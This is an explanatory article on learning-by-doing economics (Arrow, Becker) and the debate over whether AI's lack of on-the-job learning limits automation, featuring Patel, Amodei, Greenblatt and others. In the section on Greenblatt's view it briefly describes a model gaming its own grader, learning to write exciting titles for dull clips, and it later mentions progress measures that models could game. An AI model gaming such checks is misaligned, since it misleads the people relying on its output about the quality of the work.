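# Learning by doing and on-the-job skill as a limit on AI automation

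## How economists explain skill learned at work

People get better at a job by doing it, and economists call the resulting rise in productivity learning by doing. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay that AI systems' lack of such learning would delay the automation of white-collar work. People have disputed since then whether AI systems can take over that work without it.

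Most of the economics relevant to whether on-the-job skill limits AI automation goes back to two papers from 1962. In one, Kenneth Arrow described how an economy's accumulated experience makes each new machine better than the last. In the other, Gary Becker described how workers gain skill on the job and worked out whether they or their employers pay for it.

### Arrow's model: experience built into machines

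By the early 1960s economists knew that a growing stock of machines could not by itself explain the rise in output over the previous two centuries. Robert Solow and others attributed the rest to technological progress. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that they modelled this progress simply as advancing with time. Arrow objected in "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing" that projecting a trend this way was "basically a confession of ignorance" and gave policymakers nothing to act on. He instead proposed experience as the cause of technological progress.

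The best evidence for learning by doing came from aircraft factories. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type falls as bN^(−1/3), where b is the labour the first one took. Each doubling of N cuts the labour per airframe by about 21%, and each eightfold increase halves it. If the first airframe takes 1,000 hours, the eighth takes 500, the 64th takes 250 and the 1,000th takes 100.

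Learning curves like Wright's also appear outside aircraft production. The textbook chapter *Learning by Doing* (2011) mentions curves that Hirsch found for various types of machines, and the "Horndal effect", which Lundberg described at a Swedish ironworks. The Horndal works went 15 years without significant new investment, yet its output per man-hour rose by close to 2% a year.

Arrow also drew two conclusions from psychologists' work on learning. People learn by trying to solve problems, and they learn less and less from repeating the same problem. The second conclusion seems to conflict with Wright's curve, which suggests that building more of the same thing is enough for learning to continue. Arrow dealt with this by measuring experience as cumulative gross investment, meaning all the machines that the economy has ever built. Every new machine changes the conditions of work a little,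 so people face new problems and keep learning.

In the model, each machine has a serial number G, equal to the total investment up to that point. All machines have the same capacity, but later ones need fewer workers. A machine with serial number G needs a crew of size bG^(−n), where n measures how strongly experience cuts labour (n would be 1/3 on Wright's figures). Owners scrap the oldest machines once the crew's wages exceed the value of what the machine makes.

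In this model, a machine never improves once built. It needs the same size crew throughout its life, and whatever people learn in the meantime goes into the next machine. This is a simplification, and Horndal is a counterexample, because the gains there came from working the same equipment for longer.

Returns still diminish. In steady growth, total employment is proportional to G^(1−n), so if the workforce grows at rate s, output grows at s/(1−n). If n is 1/3 and the workforce grows 1% a year, output grows 1.5% a year and output per worker grows 0.5%. If the workforce stops growing, steady growth in output per worker stops too. Arrow's model also implies that private firms invest too little, because a firm that buys a machine adds to the experience that all later machine-builders use but isn't paid for it.

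Learning explains an uncertain share of the measured curve, despite the curve's neat exponent. Lower costs can themselves raise cumulative output, because when costs fall for some other reason, prices fall and customers buy more. Yet economists and governments have often assumed that cumulative output lowers costs and have set policy on that basis, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out. Jovanovic (1995) adds that firms buy part of the apparent learning by training the workforce and assigning extra engineers when a new product starts, which raises productivity for a long time afterwards. Jovanovic nevertheless finds the examples from factories and experiments too numerous to dismiss.

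### Becker's model: who pays for a worker's skill

Becker (1962) complained in *Investment in Human Capital* that theories of the firm almost always ignored the effect of production on the worker's productivity. Becker treated that effect as an investment in human capital, the skill and knowledge that raise what a person can produce. Learning on the job uses resources, including the trainee's time, the teacher's time, equipment and materials. Becker's book *Human Capital* (1964) made this analysis standard.

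Becker's central distinction is between general and specific training. General training is useful at many employers. For example, a machinist trained in the army can work in a steel mill or an aircraft factory. Specific training is useful only at the firm that gives it, or at least more useful there than elsewhere. Becker's examples include the effort firms put into familiarising new employees with their organisation. Most training combines the two kinds.

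For an employer in a competitive market who trains a new hire during the first period only, Becker derived the condition

MP0′ + G = W0 + C

Here MP0′ is the hire's potential output in the first period, meaning the value of what they could produce if no time went into training. W0 is the first-period wage. C is the full cost of training, which is the direct outlay k plus the output lost while the hire is learning. G is the employer's later return, which is the sum of (MPt − Wt)/(1 + i)^t over all later periods t, where MPt is output in period t, Wt is the wage and i is the interest rate. The condition also holds with actual first-period output, MP0, in place of MP0′, but the cost term is then only k, because MP0 already reflects the lost output.

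When training is perfectly general, rival employers will bid up the trained worker's wage by exactly as much as the worker's output has risen. G is then zero, and the condition becomes W0 = MP0′ − C. The trainee pays for the training by accepting a low wage during it. Becker therefore argued, against an older view, that firms will train people whom competitors can poach, provided the firms do not bear the cost.

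The US armed forces paid to train people in skills that civilian employers also valued, but then did not match civilian pay. They had little trouble attracting recruits to skilled jobs, but those with the most marketable skills were the least likely to re-enlist. According to Becker, well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the military.

Specific training does not raise the wage a worker could get elsewhere, so the worker has little reason to pay for it. The employer can pay instead and recover the money later, when the worker produces more than the wage, unless the worker leaves first. Becker quotes the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall's example of a head clerk whose knowledge of one business may be worthless to any other, but whose departure might cost the firm several times the clerk's salary.

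For example, suppose a hire is paid 50 per period and produces 30 in the first period, while learning, and 80 in the second. Ignoring interest, the employer loses 20 in the first period and gains 30 in the second if the hire stays. If q is the chance that the hire quits between the two periods, the expected profit is 30(1 − q) − 20, which is positive only if q is below one third. In Becker's terms, if the hire could have produced 50 from the start without training, and the training requires no direct spending, then MP0′ and W0 are both 50, C is 20 and G is 30(1 − q). The two sides of his condition are then equal when q is one third.

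Employers can influence q, the chance that a hire quits, and Becker expected them to do so by sharing both the cost and the return of training with the worker. If the same hire earns 40 in the first period and 60 in the second, the employer loses only 10 at first and gains 20 later if the hire stays, so the arrangement is profitable as long as q is below one half. The higher second-period wage also gives the hire a reason to stay.

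Later work has weakened Becker's distinction between the training employers fund and the training they don't. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, a 2002 paper on how general and specific investments interact, shows that an employer who can provide specific training also has an incentive to fund general training. Even with this correction, turnover still matters, and training still starts with a loss that only later output can make up for.

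### Where the skill sits

In Becker's account, the skill belongs to the worker, who must consent to its use and takes it along when leaving. The evidence on learning curves does not always fit this account. Jovanovic reports gains from experience of only a few percentage points in some activities that individuals carry out alone, but tenfold gains in group activities such as assembling airframes. Each worker on an airframe line is unlikely to become ten times as skilled, so some of the gain must come from how managers and engineers arrange the work.

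In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used defects per car to measure learning at a major manufacturer's assembly plant. Their detailed production data covered the hundreds of separate processes along the line. Defects fell steeply in the first weeks of production and more slowly after that, much as a learning curve would predict.

The plant started with one shift and later added a second, with different workers. The second shift's defect rates began close to the level that the first shift had reached by then. If the first crew had held most of the skill themselves, the second should have had to learn it from the beginning. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers were an important channel for learning but did not themselves retain most of the knowledge. This fits the plant's use of its own systems for measuring and improving productivity.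 For example, a worker might report that a door seal keeps slipping. If an engineer then alters the fixture that holds it, everyone who later works at that station makes fewer mistakes, including people who never knew there was a problem.

This is strong evidence that an organisation can hold skill, but it comes from one plant, in an industry that inspects its product closely and counts the faults. Much office work has no comparable checks, and feedback may arrive months late or not at all. Much of what an experienced employee knows is also tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down, such as which of a client's objections are serious or when to doubt a colleague who says work is "nearly finished". A firm can pass on an altered fixture more easily than it can pass on this knowledge. A study of car assembly cannot settle how much skill is held by the organisation, and how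 much by individual workers, in law, consulting or software.

### How a language model learns

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the main phase of training, the developer's software has the model predict the next token in an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training turns the model into a usable assistant. This usually includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

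Training a model takes a great many examples. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt, and people are generally far more sample-efficient than models are during training.

When training ends, the developer normally fixes the model's weights and releases it. Every customer then uses the same weights, and their work does not change them. The text in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time, differs from task to task. It can include instructions, company documents, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output, up to a limit in tokens.

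A model can improve by using examples and feedback in its context window, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a user corrects the way a model has classified three insurance claims, it may well classify the fourth correctly. Unless someone saves the correction, the model starts the next session with the original mistake. Developers therefore have their systems write notes to a file and load them again later. These notes preserve a lesson only as far as someone, or the model itself, can put it into words, and they help only if the right note is in the window when it is relevant.

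The other route is fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples after the main training. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects last beyond the session. But somebody has to collect suitable examples or build a grader, run the training and check that the new version has not become worse at something else. Companies mostly do this in batches, whereas an employee can take in a remark and work differently an hour later. AI researchers use the term continual learning for the ability to keep improving from experience after the main training.

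The two papers of 1962 offer a useful analogy, though Patel's argument does not rest on it. A model with fixed weights resembles one of Arrow's machines. It contains what its builders had learned by the time they finished it, it does not improve with use, and further experience improves only the next version. An employee resembles Becker's worker, who may be worth less than the wage at first and much more later. In the hiring example, a model that produced 30 in the first period would also produce 30 in the second. It would never be worth having at a price of 50 a period. At a price of 10 it would be profitable immediately, though it would still not do what the trained employee does.

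The comparison is inexact in several ways. A model can take a correction in the middle of a job through its context window, which none of Arrow's machines could do, and an owner who fine-tunes a model in effect rebuilds the machine after installing it. A model also does not quit for a better offer, so an employer who managed to teach one how a particular firm works would not face the risk that limits specific training in Becker's account. The supplier might still withdraw that version, however, and leave the employer to start again with its successor. Finally, the figure of 30 is an assumption, and a model that could already produce 80 when it arrived would not need the first period.

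## The case that missing on-the-job learning holds back automation

Patel (2025) reached his view by trying to hand some of his own office work to AI. By June 2025, he guessed he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for producing his podcast. He had language models rewrite automatically generated transcripts for readability, pick out clips to post on Twitter, and sometimes draft an essay with him passage by passage. These tasks are short and self-contained, with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model as well as any office work does. Patel rated the models "5/10" at them.

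He thought that impressive, and he accepted that models may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but he complained that their work for him did not improve. A human editor who produced a mediocre transcript in the first week would hear what was wrong with it and do better in the second. Patel wrote of models, "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box." He concluded that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

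### What a user can teach a model

Patel used the example of learning the saxophone to explain why better instructions would not solve the problem. A child normally learns by blowing, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised, and when that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, and Patel thought that users do much the same thing when they keep rewriting a model's prompt (its written instructions).

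The analogy somewhat understates how much practice models already have at writing. They are more like a professional saxophonist, who could make good use of a page of notes on how a particular band likes a tune played. The analogy works best for lessons that nobody manages to write down, and Patel's taste in clips may be one of them.

Patel did find that models learn within a session. When he and a model drafted an essay together, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions. It could then make good suggestions for the next paragraph. But when the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

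Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, extended its sessions by periodically replacing the conversation history with a summary. Patel expected such summaries to work poorly outside software engineering, because other work depends less on text. Even in software, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that it and Patel had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

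Fine-tuning with RL would make the lessons last, but Patel's human editors became very good without anyone building a practice exercise and a grader for each part of their work. They noticed small things themselves and thought hard about what the audience liked. Patel could imagine a smarter model that turned an employer's general feedback into practice problems and trained on them, but he thought this would be very hard to build and might not work for every kind of task. He also saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models.

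One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting a network's weights to fit new material can overwrite what the network had already learned. Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* traces the problem back more than 35 years to very small networks and reports that large language models still have it. Developers also have a reason to keep the weights fixed. If every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

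### How a lower starting level can win

In the earlier hiring example, an employee produces 30 in the first period, while learning, and 80 in the second. Suppose the employee then stays at 80, and an AI produces 60 in every period. The AI produces twice as much as the employee in the first period and is still ahead in total after two, but the employee's total is higher after three.

| Period | Person's output | AI's output | Person's total | AI's total |
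|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 110 | 120 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 190 | 180 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 270 | 240 |

After T periods the person's lead over the AI is 20T − 50, so it grows as long as the person stays. But if people usually quit after two periods, a typical hire yields 110, compared with 120 from the AI. The quit rate therefore affects whether a person is a better choice than an AI that does not learn, just as it determined whether Becker's employer would pay for training.

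The AI's price also matters. At a wage of 50, the trained person brings the employer a surplus of 30 a period. The AI's surplus is 60 minus its price, so at a price of 30 or less it is permanently the better buy, even though its output never catches up. Patel's argument therefore holds only if a low price cannot make up for mediocre work. That seems right for his transcripts, since two half-good transcripts are not worth one good one. It is less clear for routine customer enquiries, where a cheap, tolerable answer may be enough.

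The example also leaves out new releases, and one that arrived producing 90 would beat the trained person from the start.

### Patel's forecasts of June 2025

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even if progress in AI stalled completely. He argued that the work is so valuable, and data on each job so easy to collect, that companies would train models on one job after another. Patel disagreed. He estimated that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He expected that AI would do many subtasks fairly well, but that employers would still need people to do the jobs. Progress did not stop, so nobody can check this forecast directly.

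He also gave two dates at which he would take an even bet. The first was 2028, for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to collect receipts from different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the US tax authority.

This forecast depends more on how well models use computers than on whether they learn from an employer. Patel expected computer use to improve slowly because a model may have to work for two hours before a grader can tell whether it succeeded, and because developers lacked a large stock of recorded computer use to train on. He compared the computer-using models of 2025 to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and noted that OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

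Patel's second date was 2032, for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. Patel had no specific method in mind. He reasoned that seven years is a long time in this field, since OpenAI had released its first GPT model only seven years earlier.

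Patel stressed that he was very uncertain, and he considered superintelligence by 2028 plausible. He thought a breakthrough would become less likely after about 2030. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train leading models more than fourfold each year, and he did not think the supply of chips, electricity or money would let them keep up that pace beyond the decade.

### What the purchase of training environments reveals

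Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By then an industry was selling AI laboratories RL environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and a grader scores it. Some were for training models to use a web browser, others for training them to build financial models in Excel. Patel thought buying these environments contradicted the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. By AGI he meant something like AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He argued that there was no point in teaching models Excel beforehand if they would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't.

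Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel did not dispute this, but he argued that training a model on the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then training it again for the next small task, would not be worthwhile.

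If the classifier takes 200 hours to build and saves the biologist 50 hours a year, recovering that time takes four years, provided the laboratory does not change its slides in the meantime. A new assistant might learn the same distinction in an afternoon. Patel thought that most jobs contain many tasks like this, which differ between workplaces and even from day to day.

Patel considered two objections to his interpretation of the purchases. Some people expected the laboratories to first build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn. Patel found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. He added that an automated researcher would not need to make PowerPoint slides, yet the laboratories were paying to teach models that skill. The other objection was that teaching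 a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel agreed for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to the company.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different explanation in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. He said that Anthropic used such environments to get models to generalise and was not trying to cover every skill. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text had handled other text poorly, and general ability appeared only after developers trained models on a broad sample of the internet. Amodei expected training on a broad range of RL tasks to have the same effect.

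The purchases are good evidence that the laboratories could not yet rely on models to learn these skills at work, but weaker evidence about how long that would last. A company with software to sell this year has reason to buy an Excel environment even if it expects models to be much better at learning in two years.

### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Outside programming, firms were using AI less in 2025 than one might expect from its test scores. Patel rejected the common explanation that new technologies take time to spread, calling it "cope", a comforting excuse for what the models could not do. He argued that an AI worker with human abilities should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's entire message history in minutes and copy whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is also risky because employers struggle to tell good candidates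 from bad ones, whereas a firm could run as many copies as it liked of a model it had already vetted.

Patel quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy straight away, and argued that AGI would be able to do whatever they do. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes a similar argument from the human brain. Billions of people have basically the same kind of brain, and a person who wants to do industrial design can work out how, without anyone first running a research project on fitting human brains to the task.

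The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Patel drew from it. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes defines AGI partly by its ability to learn new skills, so we would expect AGI to fit in quickly. If today's models do not fit in like skilled immigrants, they must lack something those immigrants have, but that could be reliability as easily as on-the-job learning.

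The history of technology offers some support to both sides. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* says that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely and transport took about a hundred. Much of that delay came from the engines themselves. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not mills, and it was far too heavy for a vehicle. Electric motors also took about fifty years to transform factories, but much of the difficulty was in changing the factories, because owners had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the floor to get the full benefit.

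When Patel repeated the charge of "cope" in the interview, Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. An individual developer can start using it at once, but a large company must first put the purchase through legal, security and compliance checks. Senior managers must justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain to the people below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Amodei said big firms were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but many months later than start-ups.

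This is good evidence that adoption takes time for reasons unrelated to the models' ability, because the start-up and the large company are buying the same product. Those reasons explain a delay of months at large companies, but not Patel's own case, since he runs a small business, wanted the tools to work and had no procurement department. In the interview he gave the models perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, and he was still hiring people to do it.

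Patel and Amodei disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that procurement and rollout would cause "a slight slowdown", and Amodei said that AGI had not arrived. They disagreed more about what would happen once it did. Amodei thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after powerful AI, and could just about imagine it taking five years.

Patel had also used revenue as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December he put the laboratories' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. His figure was probably too low, because Amodei put Anthropic's revenue alone at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Even so, the gap was too large for months of legal review to explain most of it. Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, though, because competition between laboratories can keep prices far below what the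 work is worth to customers.

### Pooling what copies learn

Patel was doubtful about the next few years but had very high expectations for later ones. Unlike a person, an AI that could learn at work could learn many jobs at the same time through its copies, and its developer could combine the results in one model. That model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Patel therefore expected a sudden jump in the value of AI once models could learn this way, even if they never sped up AI research.

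Others share his view that learning at work is central. In a November 2025 conversation with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called Patel's emphasis on continual learning "important and correct". He imagined a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by working. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, objects even to the term "continual learning". "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Both are respected researchers, but they also run companies betting on this idea.

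By December 2025, Patel expected the benefits of pooling to shrink as the number of copies grew. He wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth was unlikely to find something important that all the others had missed. He guessed that the gains might follow a power law, as Wright's curve for airframes does. With Wright's exponent of one third, going from one copy to a thousand would remove 90% of the original errors, and going from a thousand to a million would remove another 9%.

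Becker's distinction between general and specific training suggests a further limit. Copies at different firms can share general skills, such as how to question a witness or check a balance sheet. But what a copy learns about one firm's clients is of little use elsewhere, and the firm may forbid the developer to share it. Patel himself argued that much of the skill in most jobs is specific to the company. The more company-specific the skill is, the less a model gains from working at thousands of other companies, although copies at the same firm could still learn from one another.

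Patel predicted that a lab would release an early version of continual learning in 2026, that its rivals would soon work out how to copy it, and that learning as good as a person's would take another five to ten years. He did not expect one lab to solve the problem and leave the rest behind.

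## The case that AI can do without it or will soon acquire it

Patel argues that AI cannot take over most white-collar jobs unless it learns on the job, and that such learning is years away. Some of his critics think a well-trained model that can read enough about an employer will not need to learn the way an employee does. Others accept that AI's inability to learn on the job matters but expect this to change soon, either because current methods keep improving or because AI systems will do the necessary research themselves.

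### Reading in place of experience

Amodei argued in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, that a model gets most of what it needs before it starts work, because training on a broad range of text and tasks gives it much wider knowledge than any one person has. The model gets the rest from its context window. He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-lived, and pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought training and in-context learning together might be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he was more confident that they would bring in trillions of dollars.

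Patel asked how such a system would replace a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei expected it to look at the earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what viewers wrote on Twitter, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought one obstacle was skill at using a computer. Models' scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in roughly fifteen months. Patel replied that choosing clips from a transcript requires no such skill, and that he still could not teach a model to do it better.

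Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI forecasts online, estimated that a context window of 15 million tokens could replace about two working years of experience, or 500 days at 30,000 tokens a day. At that rate, Patel's six months with an editor would take less than 4 million tokens. The largest context windows in early 2026, which Transformer put at one to two million tokens, would hold 33 to 67 days.

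Commenters on Patel's June 2025 essay doubted that longer context windows would work so well. One problem is the amount of computation they require. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which in its standard form compares each new token with every token before it. With fifteen times as much text in the window, each new token takes fifteen times as many comparisons, and processing the whole text takes about 225 times as many.

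Another problem is the length of context a job requires. One commenter, who had worked on long contexts for almost three years, estimated that a software engineer sees about a trillion tokens in a career. Over forty years, that is about 100 million per working day, more than 3,000 times Nesov's rate. Nobody reads that much, so the estimate makes sense only if it includes sights and sounds. Nesov's rate seems closer to what most desk jobs need, though a video editor learns partly by watching.

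The same commenter was more worried that the first few examples help a model a lot but the benefit of adding more text soon tapers off. In a related point, Patel told Amodei that users report that models handle very long contexts poorly. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers may have trained the model on shorter texts than they let customers give it, and long texts take up a lot of chip memory. That may well explain the poor handling, but it does not show that a model would have learned more by day 400 than by day 40.

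Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel in 2025 that AI doesn't need to learn the way people do. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle researchers find irresistible whether or not they need to solve it. Lambert expected larger versions of existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Patel's June 2025 essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought models would transform the world even if they stayed at roughly their current level and never learned continually.

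Patel could accept much of what Mowshowitz says. He had guessed that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped, and a loss close to that would still be an upheaval. Lambert's claim is harder to reconcile with Patel's, because Patel had seen several generations of models and still found that they did not retain his feedback.

### Programming as the test case

Amodei's best example was programming. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that the model lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel thought programming was unusual because the codebase (all of a product's source code) serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that this supported his view, because if a model can pick up from reading the codebase what a new engineer takes six months to learn, reading has replaced learning on the job.

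It is hard to fault either point, and the disagreement is really about other occupations.

A codebase usually comes with tests that show whether a change has broken something. It also records what programmers decided, though often not why. In a sales team or a law office, even the decisions may exist only in people's heads.

In February, Amodei said that models were already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but he called this "a very weak criterion". He put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. At that rate, a project that used to take 100 days would take 83 to 87.

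Later figures are much higher. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts the findings of METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

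This is strong evidence for Amodei, because models took over a large part of a skilled job before they could learn as an employee does. But the amount of code rose 45-fold while the rate of progress only doubled. Although the two comparisons start from different dates, much of the work clearly lies outside writing code. A study reported by Ars Technica and summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that human review offset the gains from coding agents, so teams produced more code but no more finished software. Reviewers may be supplying knowledge of the product that models lack, but they may also simply have too much code to read.

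### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's June 2025 essay but thought RL could work much as human learning does. In his account, people at work find out that something went well or badly by hearing it from a colleague or looking at the result, and the brain then makes something like an RL update. Greenblatt thought AI systems were worse than people at two parts of this process but improving at both.

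A learner must be able to judge its own work, and that judgement must stay reliable once the learner is trained to score well on it. For example, a model that rates its clips by how exciting their titles sound may learn to write exciting titles for dull clips. People also need fewer examples to learn, partly because they can work out what caused a problem. Greenblatt thought fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably be enough for Patel's own podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

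Developers can also make up for inefficient learning by training a model once and deploying many copies, which Greenblatt called "learn once deploy many". Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn some accounting software, and each hour of practice costs the same for both. If 100,000 copies then use the skill, the training cost per copy is a hundredth of what it costs to train one person.

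Greenblatt also estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI training runs to reach 10^27 soon, about 3,300 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as a person and used no more computation than a brain could fit thousands of lifetimes of learning into one run and become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best human learners.

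Spreading the cost of training over many copies saves less when only one firm can use the knowledge. If ten copies use the skill instead of 100,000, each copy costs as much to train as 100 people. Patel adds in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that chips run a model efficiently only when they serve thousands of requests at once with the same weights. A large company could keep its own version of a model busy, but an individual with a personal version might use computing power over 100 times less efficiently. Small add-ons to shared weights would avoid much of this inefficiency, if they can hold what the model needs to learn.

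Repeated updates can also erode a model's existing abilities, whereas an employee can take hundreds of corrections in a year without forgetting how to write. Patel discussed this problem with three AI researchers, including Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026). According to a Chinese-language report, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that models fine-tuned on examples begin to lose their general abilities after hundreds of small updates. RL changes the weights less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

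The three researchers nevertheless expected developers to go from releasing new versions every three months to every week, then every day and eventually every hour. They thought continual learning would be solved at that point. If they are right, Greenblatt's view may prove correct without any single breakthrough.

### Leaving the problem to automated researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Patel in 2025 that their only serious disagreement was about when AI would learn on the job as humans do. Patel gave even odds that it would by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI to become a superhuman programmer by early 2028 and then speed up research on algorithms. Once AI had fully automated that research, he expected progress to accelerate further, so that an advance that might otherwise have come in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

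Patel objected in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that an AI without a child's ability to learn was unlikely to solve a problem that people had worked on for decades without success. By 13 November 2026 he had largely abandoned this objection. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought this plausible in 2027. He wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, and possibly in only a couple of months.

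Besides the figures from Anthropic, Patel's main reason was progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics. These systems lacked a child's ability to learn and still solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so the general form of his December objection no longer holds.

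Patel accepted the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI had shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But he thought this mattered less in AI research, where laboratories will accept any method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody can explain why it works. Mathematicians, by contrast, value a proof largely for the understanding it brings.

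In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 24 November, he still thought that existing models' weak learning made them less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, saying that it could solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". However, he no longer believed that this weakness would also delay the research needed to overcome it. He now expected AI researchers with narrow skills to make as much progress in a single year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expected the resulting models to be generally capable.

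One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that much of the work is defining a measure of progress that a model cannot game. Patel suggested several, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods developed for one task often work on others. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images. The video-game test comes closest to learning on the job, but a game usually shows the score at once, while an editor may wait weeks to find out what the audience liked.

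O'Neill raised a different doubt in September. He distinguished research with a measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. His example was the move from teaching AI through games to training it to predict text, which he credited to human intuition. If continual learning needs a similar change of direction, a system that excels at improving a score might miss it. Lambert likewise expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years, but in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) he doubts that this will make them "dramatically different in nature".

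Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), he gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees about a 20% chance that runaway progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep accelerating research for long when the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as the need for so much data to "melt away" once AI has automated the research.

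Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam in 2027, so he evidently does not take success at games as a sign that full automation is close. Mowshowitz's view falls between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Even if automated researchers find a method, a model that uses it will still have to learn each job. It might learn Patel's taste faster than a person would, but it would need his reactions, and he can watch only so many edits in a day.

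### What became of the forecast for 2026

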